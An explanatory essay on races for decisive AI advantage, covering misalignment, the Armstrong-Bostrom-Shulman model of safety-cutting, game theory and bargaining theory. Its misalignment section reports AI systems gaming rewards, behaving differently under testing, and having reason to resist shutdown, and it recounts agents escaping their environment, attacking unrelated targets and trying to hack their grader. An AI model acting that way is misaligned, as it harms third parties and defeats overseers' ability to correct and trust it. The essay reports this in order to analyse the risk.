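# How racing for decisive AI advantage raises the risk of misalignment and lowers what every faction can expect

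## What the factions are racing for and how all of them can lose

A race for decisive AI advantage is a competition to be the first to build an artificial intelligence (AI) so powerful that whoever controls it can overrule everyone else. The competitors are *factions*, meaning any groups that want their own values or interests to shape the future, including companies, states and ideological groups. Critics worry about this competition because a faction can improve its chance of finishing first by taking fewer precautions, which also makes it more likely that the winning system escapes human control. If that happens, the faction that built it loses along with everyone else.

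Academic work on AI races goes back at least to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety. By 2024 the idea of a race had reached the US Congress, whose advisory commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at most mental work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), doubt that China is racing toward AGI, at least so far. The word "race" fits the AI companies better, and in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) the media scholar Dave Karpf describes a handful of them in "an outright race to win market share".

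### What a decisive advantage would be

A *decisive advantage* would be a lead in AI that rivals could not undo, because its holder could overrule all of them, by force if necessary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition: advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". Most technological leads, by contrast, fade as competitors copy the product, hire away the engineers or find another route.

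The main reason to expect AI to confer such a lead is that AI can help to improve AI. Rendall and colleagues describe several feedback loops that could reinforce one another, in which AI systems help to engineer better AI systems, design better chips, and produce more of those chips. If each gain sped up the next, the result would be an "intelligence explosion", and a head start of a few months might grow into a very large lead. The explosion could quickly lead to *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human. Software is also easy to copy, so a faction with one excellent artificial scientist would soon have as many as its computers could run. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI now helps to build its successors. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, and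 is well placed to see this. However, a faction that gained such a lead might not be able to keep it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes two conditions that would have to hold for the advantage to be military. AI capability would have to jump very fast, since gradual progress would give rivals time to build their own systems or intervene. The new AI would also have to break nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear-armed rival could no longer threaten to strike back. Both conditions would be hard to meet. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence.

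Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether a narrow lead would be decisive. If AI capability could be numbered in levels, a faction at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but gain little over one at level 29. A wide gap is also hard to hold, because spies can steal a finished model and saboteurs can attack a data centre. These doubts make a decisive advantage less likely, but a government that merely believes its rival might get one still has a reason to race.

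### What misalignment means

An AI system is *aligned*, roughly, if it acts as its designers or users intend, and *misaligned* if it does not. Alignment is difficult because developers shape a system's goals through training, largely by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing the goals in line by line. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways for this to go wrong. First, the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. Second, reward acts only on behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. The difference may show only later, in situations that the training never covered. Testing is of limited help because the most advanced models can often tell a test from real use and sometimes behave differently when tested.

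A wrong goal is a nuisance in a weak AI system but could be much worse in a very capable one, because resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. Such a system would have reason to resist correction or shutdown even if it had no ill will toward people.

A small real case occurred in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task, and they tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt. The incident is good evidence that current training leaves serious misalignment in place. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could stop a stronger system that misbehaved in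 the same way, and experts remain far apart on that question. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that there was none.

### Three outcomes

For any one faction, a race can end in three ways. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call them a safe win, a safe loss and a catastrophe:

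- **Its own victory.** The faction's AI works as intended, and its values shape the future.
- **A rival's victory.** Somebody else's AI works as intended. The losing faction gets a future it did not choose, though perhaps one with new medicines and a good deal of wealth in it.
- **Catastrophe.** The winner's AI is misaligned, people lose control of it permanently, and no faction's values prevail.

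Armstrong and colleagues score these outcomes from 0 for a disaster to 1 for a faction's own success. A rival's success scores 1 minus the *enmity*, which measures how much worse the faction considers a rival's victory than its own. At an enmity of 0 the faction does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If catastrophe were impossible and enmity were at its maximum, the factions would be competing for a fixed prize. Two evenly matched factions would each have a 50% chance of winning it, and anything that raised one side's chance to 60% would cut the other's to 40%. But if the haste of the race creates a 20% risk of catastrophe, the evenly matched factions each have only a 40% chance of getting what they want, and there is a 20% chance that neither does.

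Roussel and colleagues call this a public cost because the developer and the rival both bear it. In an ordinary market, a cautious runner-up can profit when the leader's product fails, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to AGI, points out that waiting gives no such protection when the leader's mistake also ruins the runner-up.

### Expected value

The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% confident of controlling it. If it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence instead and either loses control of it or becomes dominant, which American planners consider equally bad. If those two results and an American loss of control each have a value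 of 0, and every other result has a value of 1, then building has an expected value of 0.9 and abstaining 0.8. A state that considers only its own survival would therefore build, accepting a 10% risk to humanity.

But the answer depends heavily on the estimates. Suppose the Chinese system would certainly stay under control, and the planners, on reflection, valued life under Chinese dominance at 0.6 instead of 0. Abstaining would then be worth 0.8 plus 0.2 times 0.6, or 0.92, which is more than building is worth. If that value stayed at 0 but American restraint lowered the chance of China going ahead from 20% to 5%, abstaining would be worth 0.95. The 90% could also fall if hurrying left less time to make the system safe.

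### Two games that look alike

A calculation of this kind treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival is making its own calculation. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, handles this with the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Both going to the first shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second, because a friend who switched would end up alone. The concept identifies which combinations are stable, but not which of those will come about or whether they are good.

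The standard example of a bad one is the *prisoner's dilemma*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, two researchers named Flood and Dresher had a pair of colleagues play a game of this type a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prison sentences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to set out how supporters of racing see the contest, with higher numbers better:

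| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0), and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the only equilibrium, and a promise to hold back does not change it, because each side gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its word.

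The *trust dilemma* differs in one comparison. Its usual illustration is a hunt, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* tells in a few lines. Two hunters can catch a deer only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the deer, but a hunter who waits for the deer while the other goes off after a hare gets nothing. Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence has this structure, and give these payoffs:

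| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B races, A should still race (a payoff of 1 against 0). If B holds back, A should now hold back too (10 against 2). There are two equilibria, one where both race and one where both hold back. The obstacle to reaching the second, better one is each faction's doubt about what the other will do.

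Only the order of the numbers matters in either table, not the size of the 10. The important payoff is the one for racing alone, which is the best result in the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rank it below mutual restraint because even a lone racer may provoke a war, lose control of its own system, or give a few people at home more power than a democracy can survive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower it only from 4 to 3. This equals the payoff for mutual restraint, so racing is no longer always the better choice.

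### Conflict cost, and what the views disagree about

In both games, both sides do worse if they both race than if they both hold back. A faction's *conflict cost* is the expected value it gives up because the sides race instead of settling. A *settlement* is an agreement that gives each faction a share of the future, or of control over it. The conflict cost is what the faction could expect under the settlement minus what it could expect from the race, allowing for the chances that it wins, that a rival wins and that nobody does. This can differ between factions. A faction far in the lead might expect more from racing than from the share on offer, in which case its conflict cost would be negative and it would have no selfish reason to sign.

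In late 2026 the leading developers say openly that they are under pressure not to slow down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of their employees made the same complaint to the US government. Karpf notes that when Amodei called in September for a slower pace across the industry, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. That same month the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected any pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

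There are three broad views on what the factions should do. Rendall, Dung, Katzke and their co-authors hold that a race harms every side, including the likely winner. Others go further and argue that a faction should prefer a guaranteed share of the future to a gamble on all of it. A third camp thinks winning is worth the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the survival of the free world depended on staying ahead of China, and that a healthy lead could later allow time for safety work. Some positions combine parts of these views. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, for example, Amodei (2026) wants AI progress to slow down but rejects a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not win the race.

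Much of the disagreement is over the three numbers in the American example. The first is the 90% chance that the builder keeps control. If racing lowers it only slightly, the critics lose their main argument. The second is the value of a rival's victory, which Bessent seems to put near zero; if China pulled ahead, he said, "nothing else matters". The lower a faction puts this value, the larger the risks it will run to finish first. The third, the 20%, reflects what the rival does while one holds back, and so whether restraint can be made to last. Even a faction that fears catastrophe and could tolerate its rival's victory may race if it expects the rival to race anyway.

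## Why competing teams cut safety: the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In the two games above, each side either races or holds back. Real precautions come in degrees, since a developer can test a system for another month, another week or not at all. Armstrong and colleagues built their 2013 model to find out how much competition would lead teams to cut precautions. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016.

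### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. This capability is random, with every value from 0 to a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

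The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. As before, a team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity.

How much a team gains by skimping on safety depends heavily on μ, the highest capability a team can have. Full precautions lower a team's score by one point. If μ is 1, the best possible team scores 1 − 1 = 0 with full precautions, which only ties it with the worst possible team taking none, so skipping precautions can make up for any lack of skill. If μ is 10, that point is only a tenth of the range of capability, and skill decides most races. Armstrong and colleagues treat μ largely as a fact about the technology, though they suggest steering research toward approaches in which skimping gains little.

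### How far the cutting goes

The model is easiest to solve when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. The assumption fits less well today, because developers can at least test one another's released products.

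Teams that know nothing have no reason to behave differently, so in the natural equilibrium they all choose the same s. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This turns defeat into victory only if the team's capability is less than ε below that of its strongest rival. Since every capability up to μ is equally likely, the chance of this is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. The winner's AI works with probability s either way, so winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. The cut therefore gains the team εse/μ.

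The price is extra risk in the races that the team would have won anyway. It wins one race in n, so the cut costs it ε/n. Teams go on cutting while the gain exceeds the cost, and they stop when se/μ = 1/n. Rearranged, this is

s = μ/(en),

with a ceiling of 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

For two teams that are full enemies (n = 2, e = 1), with μ set to 1, the formula gives s = 1/2, a 50% chance of disaster. If both teams were at a safety level of 0.8, a team that cut its level by 0.01 would gain 0.008 from better odds of winning and lose 0.005 from the added risk of disaster, so both would keep cutting. At 0.3, the same cut would gain only 0.003 and still lose 0.005, so both would do better to add precautions. Teams stop cutting at 1/2 because winning is worth less as the winner's AI becomes more dangerous.

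With five teams at full enmity, s drops to 1/5 and the risk rises to 4/5. Cutting safety gains a team as much as before, but each team now wins only one race in five, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster. Lower enmity reduces the risk. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk is zero.

### How hostile is an enmity of 0.5?

A team's enmity is the largest chance of disaster it would accept in order to win in place of a rival that was certain to win safely. At an enmity of 1, the team would accept any risk short of certainty. An enmity of 0.5 is already very hostile, since the team would accept a 50% chance of disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, compares an equivalent bet to Russian roulette and thinks almost everyone would refuse it, whatever the prize.

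Polborn also retells how Manhattan Project physicists worried for a time that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity. He later said he would stop only if the odds of igniting the atmosphere were above about three in a million. If he thought a German victory was otherwise certain, that threshold implies an enmity toward Nazi Germany of about 0.000003.

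Hardly anyone in the present contest talks like Compton, and Bessent's remark about China suggests much higher enmity. Still, if Polborn is right about ordinary people, the example of two full enemies is close to a worst case. Two ignorant teams at μ = 1 cut safety only if their enmity is above 0.5. With five teams the threshold falls to 0.2, so a crowded race can be dangerous even among moderate rivals. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* also raises the possibility that a team may decide against cutting corners if it fears an accident more than its enemy's victory.

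Roussel and colleagues allow the loss from catastrophe to exceed the gain from winning, which they present as a departure from the 2013 model. Once the payoffs are rescaled, this change is equivalent to lowering enmity (e) in that model. If victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and catastrophe −1, then the rival's victory lies halfway between the other two outcomes, so e is 0.5. If catastrophe is worth −9, e is 0.1. The 2013 model therefore already treats disaster as worse than defeat whenever e is below 1, and as far worse when e is low.

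People can also reduce enmity, at least to some extent. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profit it makes by winning. If the losers see some value in where the money goes, the pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, so firms behave as if their enmity were lower.

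### What the race costs each team

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the risk of disaster but not what each team can expect from the race. The second quantity follows easily from their set-up. All teams choose the same safety level, so each wins one race in n. Its expected payoff is

(1/n) × s + ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − e) × s = s[1 − e(n − 1)/n].

Bova and colleagues use the same expression when capabilities are public, but replace s with the winner's average safety. The part in square brackets is what each team could expect if everyone took full precautions, and racing multiplies it by s.

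For two full enemies at μ = 1, the bracket is 0.5 and s is 0.5, so each team expects 0.25. Each finishes first half the time, as it would have if neither had cut safety, so the cuts only add danger. Compared with an agreement that both take full precautions, each team loses 0.25, half of what it could have had. Five full enemies do much worse, with each expecting 0.04 instead of the 0.2 it could expect if all took full precautions.

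Neither of the two enemies can fix this alone. If one takes full precautions while the other keeps its safety level at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight and its expected payoff falls to 0.125. Each team also has an incentive to break an agreement to take full precautions. By secretly cutting its safety level to about 0.82, a team raises its own expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.54 and lowers its rival's to 0.33. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each team chooses from a range of safety levels instead of two options.

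In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that split their resources between speed and safety. They find that in a large enough market, firms keep racing rather than quit, even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that quits would still suffer if a catastrophe happened, so it may as well stay in and "hope to be the one that wins".

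### What changes when teams know more

Next, suppose that each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, which Armstrong and colleagues call private information. Safety now varies with capability, so write it as s(x) for a team of capability x. That team wins if all its rivals have lower capabilities, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. The same comparison of gain and cost leads to the condition

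s(x) × e × (n − 1) = x × (1 − s′(x)),

where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability. It appears because stronger rivals also take more precautions, which bunches the scores together and lets a small cut overtake more of them. The solution is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1. Weaker teams gamble more. Of two full enemies, one with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and one with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.45.

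To find the overall risk, one averages 1 − s(x) over the possible capabilities of the winner, who is always the most capable team. If μ is below en − e + 1, the result is

1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)],

and if μ is above it, (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ]. For two full enemies at μ = 1, the winner's average capability is 2/3, its average safety level is half of that, and the risk is 2/3.

With public information, every team knows every team's capability, and the important number is the gap between the top two, Δ (delta). If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up must choose a level just below s − Δ to overtake it, which gives the runner-up an expected utility of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected utility is (1 − e)s. The runner-up gains by overtaking only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e without being overtaken. Against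 a full enemy (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.1 takes a 90% risk of disaster, and one that is ahead by 0.7 takes a 30% risk.

Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] when μ is below e. When μ is above e, one adds (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] to this, because some leaders are then far enough ahead to take full precautions. Two full enemies at μ = 1 have an average gap of 1/3, so the risk is again 2/3. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for several kinds of race:

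| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. A team that knows nothing has to assume it is average, with a fair amount to lose by being careless. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose, because it will rarely win without taking risks. Its stronger rivals know this, so they take fewer precautions too. In the first row, even the strongest possible team with private information takes no more precautions than every team takes under ignorance. With public information, a leader that is far ahead does take more care, but in that row only one race in four has a gap wide enough to make the winner safer than an ignorant team would be.

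Knowledge also lowers the teams' expected payoffs. At μ = 1, two teams that are full enemies expect 0.25 each if they know nothing about capabilities, and about 0.17 each on average if they learn their own capabilities or everyone's.

The last row shows why public information can be much worse than private information when skill matters more. With private information, a reckless team can win only if all the teams are weak, and the chance of that shrinks like 1/μⁿ as μ grows. With public information, a reckless team can win as long as the top two teams are close, and the chance of that shrinks only like 1/μ.

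The result for two teams with private information at μ = 1 looks suspicious. The formula gives a risk of at least 1/3 for any enmity above zero, yet teams with zero enmity do not care who wins and so have no reason to take any risk. The jump arises from the rule that the highest score always wins. When enmity is tiny, the scores bunch so tightly that a trivial cut in safety can decide the race.

### Adding luck

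Real research involves luck, so a team that is slightly behind sometimes wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add this luck to the model and apply it to two states. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in score and on the race's *decisiveness*, m. At m = 0, each state has an equal chance of winning, whatever their scores. At m = 10, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 73% of the time. In the limit as m grows, the state with the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model.

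Luck matters most when two rivals know they are equal. Under the 2013 rule they take no precautions, because the gap between them is zero and the slightest cut in safety wins the race. When luck also affects the outcome, a small cut ε raises a team's chance of winning by only εm/4. Setting the gain, εsem/4, equal to the loss, ε/2, gives a safety level of s = 2/(em). Two teams with full enmity (e = 1) would then choose a safety level of 0.2 at m = 10 and 0.5 at m = 4, and would take full precautions at m = 2. The odd result about tiny enmities also disappears, since safety rises to its maximum as enmity approaches zero.

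Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that ignorance is never more dangerous than private information, but they find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is quite decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two when decisiveness, m, rises above about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below that, the benefit of showing weak states that they are too far behind for racing to be worthwhile outweighs the harm of showing close rivals how close they are.

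So the advice to keep capabilities secret holds only for some races, and perhaps only for part of a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows how much extra effort will help, and high near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a weapon, and the work then became secret and hurried. Nobody has measured m for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues admit it is hard to quantify.

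Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases are less convincing than their mathematics. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States gambled because it wrongly thought it was weak, and they suggest that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the buildup. That is plausible, but the episode is mostly about how many missiles the Americans built. It is weak evidence of whether they took fewer precautions in building them, which is what the model is about.

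### Whether more competitors make it worse

Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams always raises the risk under public information. With no information, it does so whenever the risk is above zero. With private information, adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is about 2% with two teams and about 0.5% with five, because it is unlikely that all five are weak.

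Polborn concludes that the risk is usually highest with two rivals. In this model every player ends up with a usable technology, and the least careful player sets the risk for all. In one example, each player values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and small advantages count for a great deal. The risk in the best equilibrium is then 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. Risk falls because a small advantage is less likely to win a contest with more players, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each player however many there are. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, since one careful player cannot lower the risk while the others remain careless.

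The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness does harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's does. A team in a large field will probably lose, so it has little reason to worry about its own safety level. In Polborn's model, a loser's carelessness can also be fatal, so a team has reason to worry about its own safety level even in a large field.

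Bueno de Mesquita, Polborn and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and raises the risk. Their result supports the original view that more competitors increase the risk, for companies that compete for the same chips and engineers. It doesn't show that mergers always help, but a policy of encouraging new entrants to improve safety would need better support than Polborn's first model provides.

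### Where the simplifications matter

The 2013 model assumes that full precautions remove all danger, which nobody can promise for a real AI. If even the most careful team has a 10% chance of disaster, the teams still choose the same safety level, because every gain and loss in the calculation shrinks by a tenth. The risk rises from 50% to 55% for the two full enemies at μ = 1, and from zero to 10% for the moderate rivals who took full precautions.

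The assumption at the other end of the scale is more of a problem. Racing looks so ruinous because the model assumes that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose instead that such a team would cause one only 15% of the time, the figure that Roussel and colleagues adopt for racing. The two full enemies would now drop their precautions altogether, since a win is worth so much more than the safety they give up. They would be less careful than in the original example but lose less by it, with each expecting 0.425 instead of the 0.5 it could have had. Racing still leaves both teams worse off, but how much worse depends heavily on how dangerous a hastily built AI is.

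Armstrong and colleagues also count only the winner's precautions. But a losing team may run dangerous tests during the race, and Roussel and colleagues point out that it may build its own system afterward. Emery-Xu and colleagues study the case where the loser's precautions matter too. If they matter as much as the winner's, two full enemies who know nothing about their capabilities choose a safety level of 0.25 at μ = 1, under the rule that the highest score wins. The risk rises from 50% to 75% because each team's precautions now partly protect its rival's victory, which a full enemy does not value.

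Teams in the model choose once and cannot react to each other. The model therefore probably overstates the incentive to cut safety, since a real rival that notices a cut can respond by cutting safety too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms adjust their speed continually, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that hidden capabilities make a shared slowdown harder to sustain, which is another reason to doubt that keeping rivals uninformed makes a race safer.

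Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a faction would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory. The formula for s still works there, but the claim that racing hurts everyone fails once enmity is high enough. For two teams the expected payoff is s(1 − e/2), which falls to zero at an enmity of 2. Above that, each team prefers certain disaster to an even chance of either team winning safely, so the two would have no reason to agree on precautions. At an enmity of 3 and μ = 1, for example, full precautions would give each side −0.5, while the race gives it about −0.08.

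## The case for dividing the future instead of fighting for all of it

An agreement on precautions would make a race safer, but the winner would still take everything. A settlement could also divide the prize. Brian Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) that factions with different values should usually prefer dividing it to fighting over it, even if they care nothing about what the others want. Tomasik's own aim is to reduce suffering, and he recommends compromise because it would get people with that aim more of what they want.

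### The ecologists and the animal welfarists

In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitat disappears. The two groups are racing to control the first AGI, and the winner will impose its values on everything humanity can ever reach. Each side scores total victory as 100 and defeat as 0. If they are evenly matched, each has an expected score of 0.5 × 100 = 50.

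Suppose the ecologists care more about the variety of species than the number of animals, and more about large, majestic animals than termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. They would keep some of every species, and might add robot animals or simulated wildlife that did not suffer. Tomasik guesses that each side would find this about 60% as good as victory. Each would then have about 60 points for certain instead of a gamble worth 50, so by fighting, each side would give up about 10 points in expectation.

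Tomasik draws the possible settlements as a curve on a graph, with one side's score on each axis. To illustrate it he uses the formula

ecologists' score = 100 − (welfarists' score)²/100.

The curve is concave, or bulges outward, because each side can give up the things it values least first. If the ecologists start with everything, the welfarists' first 10 points cost the ecologists only 1 point, while the last 10, from 90 to 100, cost them 19. The expected results of a fight lie on the straight line between the two total victories. The curve is above this line except at its ends, so unless one side is certain to win, some settlement gives both more than they expect from fighting. The two sides score equally on this curve at about 62 points each.

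### Why the shares follow power

Tomasik thinks each side's share should depend on its chance of winning a fight, since no faction has a reason to accept less than it expects from fighting. Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance. A fight is then worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists, so the ecologists would refuse the equal settlement, which is worth 62 to each side. To choose among the settlements that both would accept, Tomasik uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. It gives the welfarists about 34, a gain of 14, and the ecologists about 88, a gain of 8.

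Tomasik admits that this amounts to "might makes right". Equal shares would fit better with common ideas of fairness and democracy, but he sees no way to avoid weighting shares by power. The rule gives nothing to a faction with no chance of winning, and most of the world's people have no chance of winning an AI race.

A weak faction with growing support has a reason to wait before settling. Tomasik considers the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering one such faction, and would not want it to settle too early for too little. He compares it to a startup whose founders must decide whether to sell. Waiting can also go badly, as it did for Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google and by 2012 was worth less than that.

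### Why a costly fight leaves room for a deal

Tomasik's argument resembles an older one about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight at all when war takes money and lives from both sides. They would be better off agreeing in advance to whatever division the war would produce.

In Fearon's example, two states bargain over $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if a state would win with probability p, both sides prefer a deal to war when that state's share is between p minus its own costs and p plus its rival's costs, with costs measured as fractions of the prize. Fearon calls this the *bargaining range*. If one state had an 80% chance of winning, it would accept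 anything above $60, and its rival would accept anything above zero.

### Different wants and avoided costs

The ecologists and welfarists gain from a settlement because they want different things. Fearon's two states both want dollars, and they gain only by avoiding the cost of a war. This matters for AI because rivals may want exactly the same resources. Tomasik concedes in a footnote that if two factions' values are mutually exclusive and neither minds risk, a guaranteed two-thirds of the resources is worth no more to them than a two-thirds chance of getting everything. That is true if fighting destroys nothing, but otherwise the factions can share whatever they save by not fighting, however similar or opposed their wants are. In an AI race the main loss is the added risk of catastrophe, which lowers both sides' expected winnings just as the $20 cost of war does in Fearon's example.

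A deal is even more attractive to factions that dislike risk. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both governments have logarithmic preferences, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each would therefore value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give it 5,000. Each would accept an even split unless its own chance of winning exceeded about 92%.

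The gain from a deal shrinks as the odds become lopsided. At even odds, 98% of the resources are left over after each side gets the minimum it would accept. That share falls to 60% at odds of 90 to 10, and to 9% at 99 to 1. Forethought concludes that the rivals should make a deal before they find out who is ahead.

These percentages depend heavily on the logarithmic preferences, which make a 50% chance of everything worth only as much as a guaranteed 1% of it. Two governments that valued every extra unit equally would gain almost nothing from the split except avoiding the losses from fighting.

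### Disagreement and bluffing

Compromise is less common than its apparent benefits would suggest. Tomasik recalls that in 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a deal between charities on opposite sides of the debates over gun control and abortion. Instead of spending money to offset each other's efforts, they would give some of it to a cause they both supported. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that did this. One explanation he offers is that each side overrates its own effectiveness.

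Overconfidence would also ruin the bargain between Fearon's two states. If both are sure of victory, each values war at 100 − 20 = $80, and no division of $100 can give $80 to both. Rational rivals with the same information should agree on the odds, so in principle they could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know. But each has a reason to bluff, because a state that looks stronger can demand a larger share. A state may also need to hide its strengths, since a plan of attack can fail once the enemy knows about it. Fearon argues that a state may therefore have to run a real risk of war to prove that it isn't bluffing.

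Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that long wars happen because each side hides its strength and resolve, since after a few years of fighting the two sides usually know these things about each other well. An AI race might end before the rivals learned that much.

Shared ignorance is much less of an obstacle to a settlement than secrecy. If neither faction has any idea who would win, both should put the odds near even, and they can settle on that basis. Ignorance was also the safest condition in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race.

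### Promises that one side will outgrow

A harder problem arises when the balance of power is about to change. Suppose the two states agree to take $50 each next year, but by then state A will be strong enough to win a war 90% of the time. War would then be worth 10 − 20 = −$10 to state B, so B would give up its whole share rather than fight, and A would have an incentive to demand it. Since B can foresee this, it does better to fight now, while war is still worth $30 to it. A also gets only $30 from that war. Both states would have been better off with $50 each, but A has no way to bind itself to the agreement.

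Fearon explains preventive wars this way. Nobody is bluffing or mistaken about the odds, and A need not be unusually greedy. Powell traces several kinds of failed bargain to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme example of such a shift.

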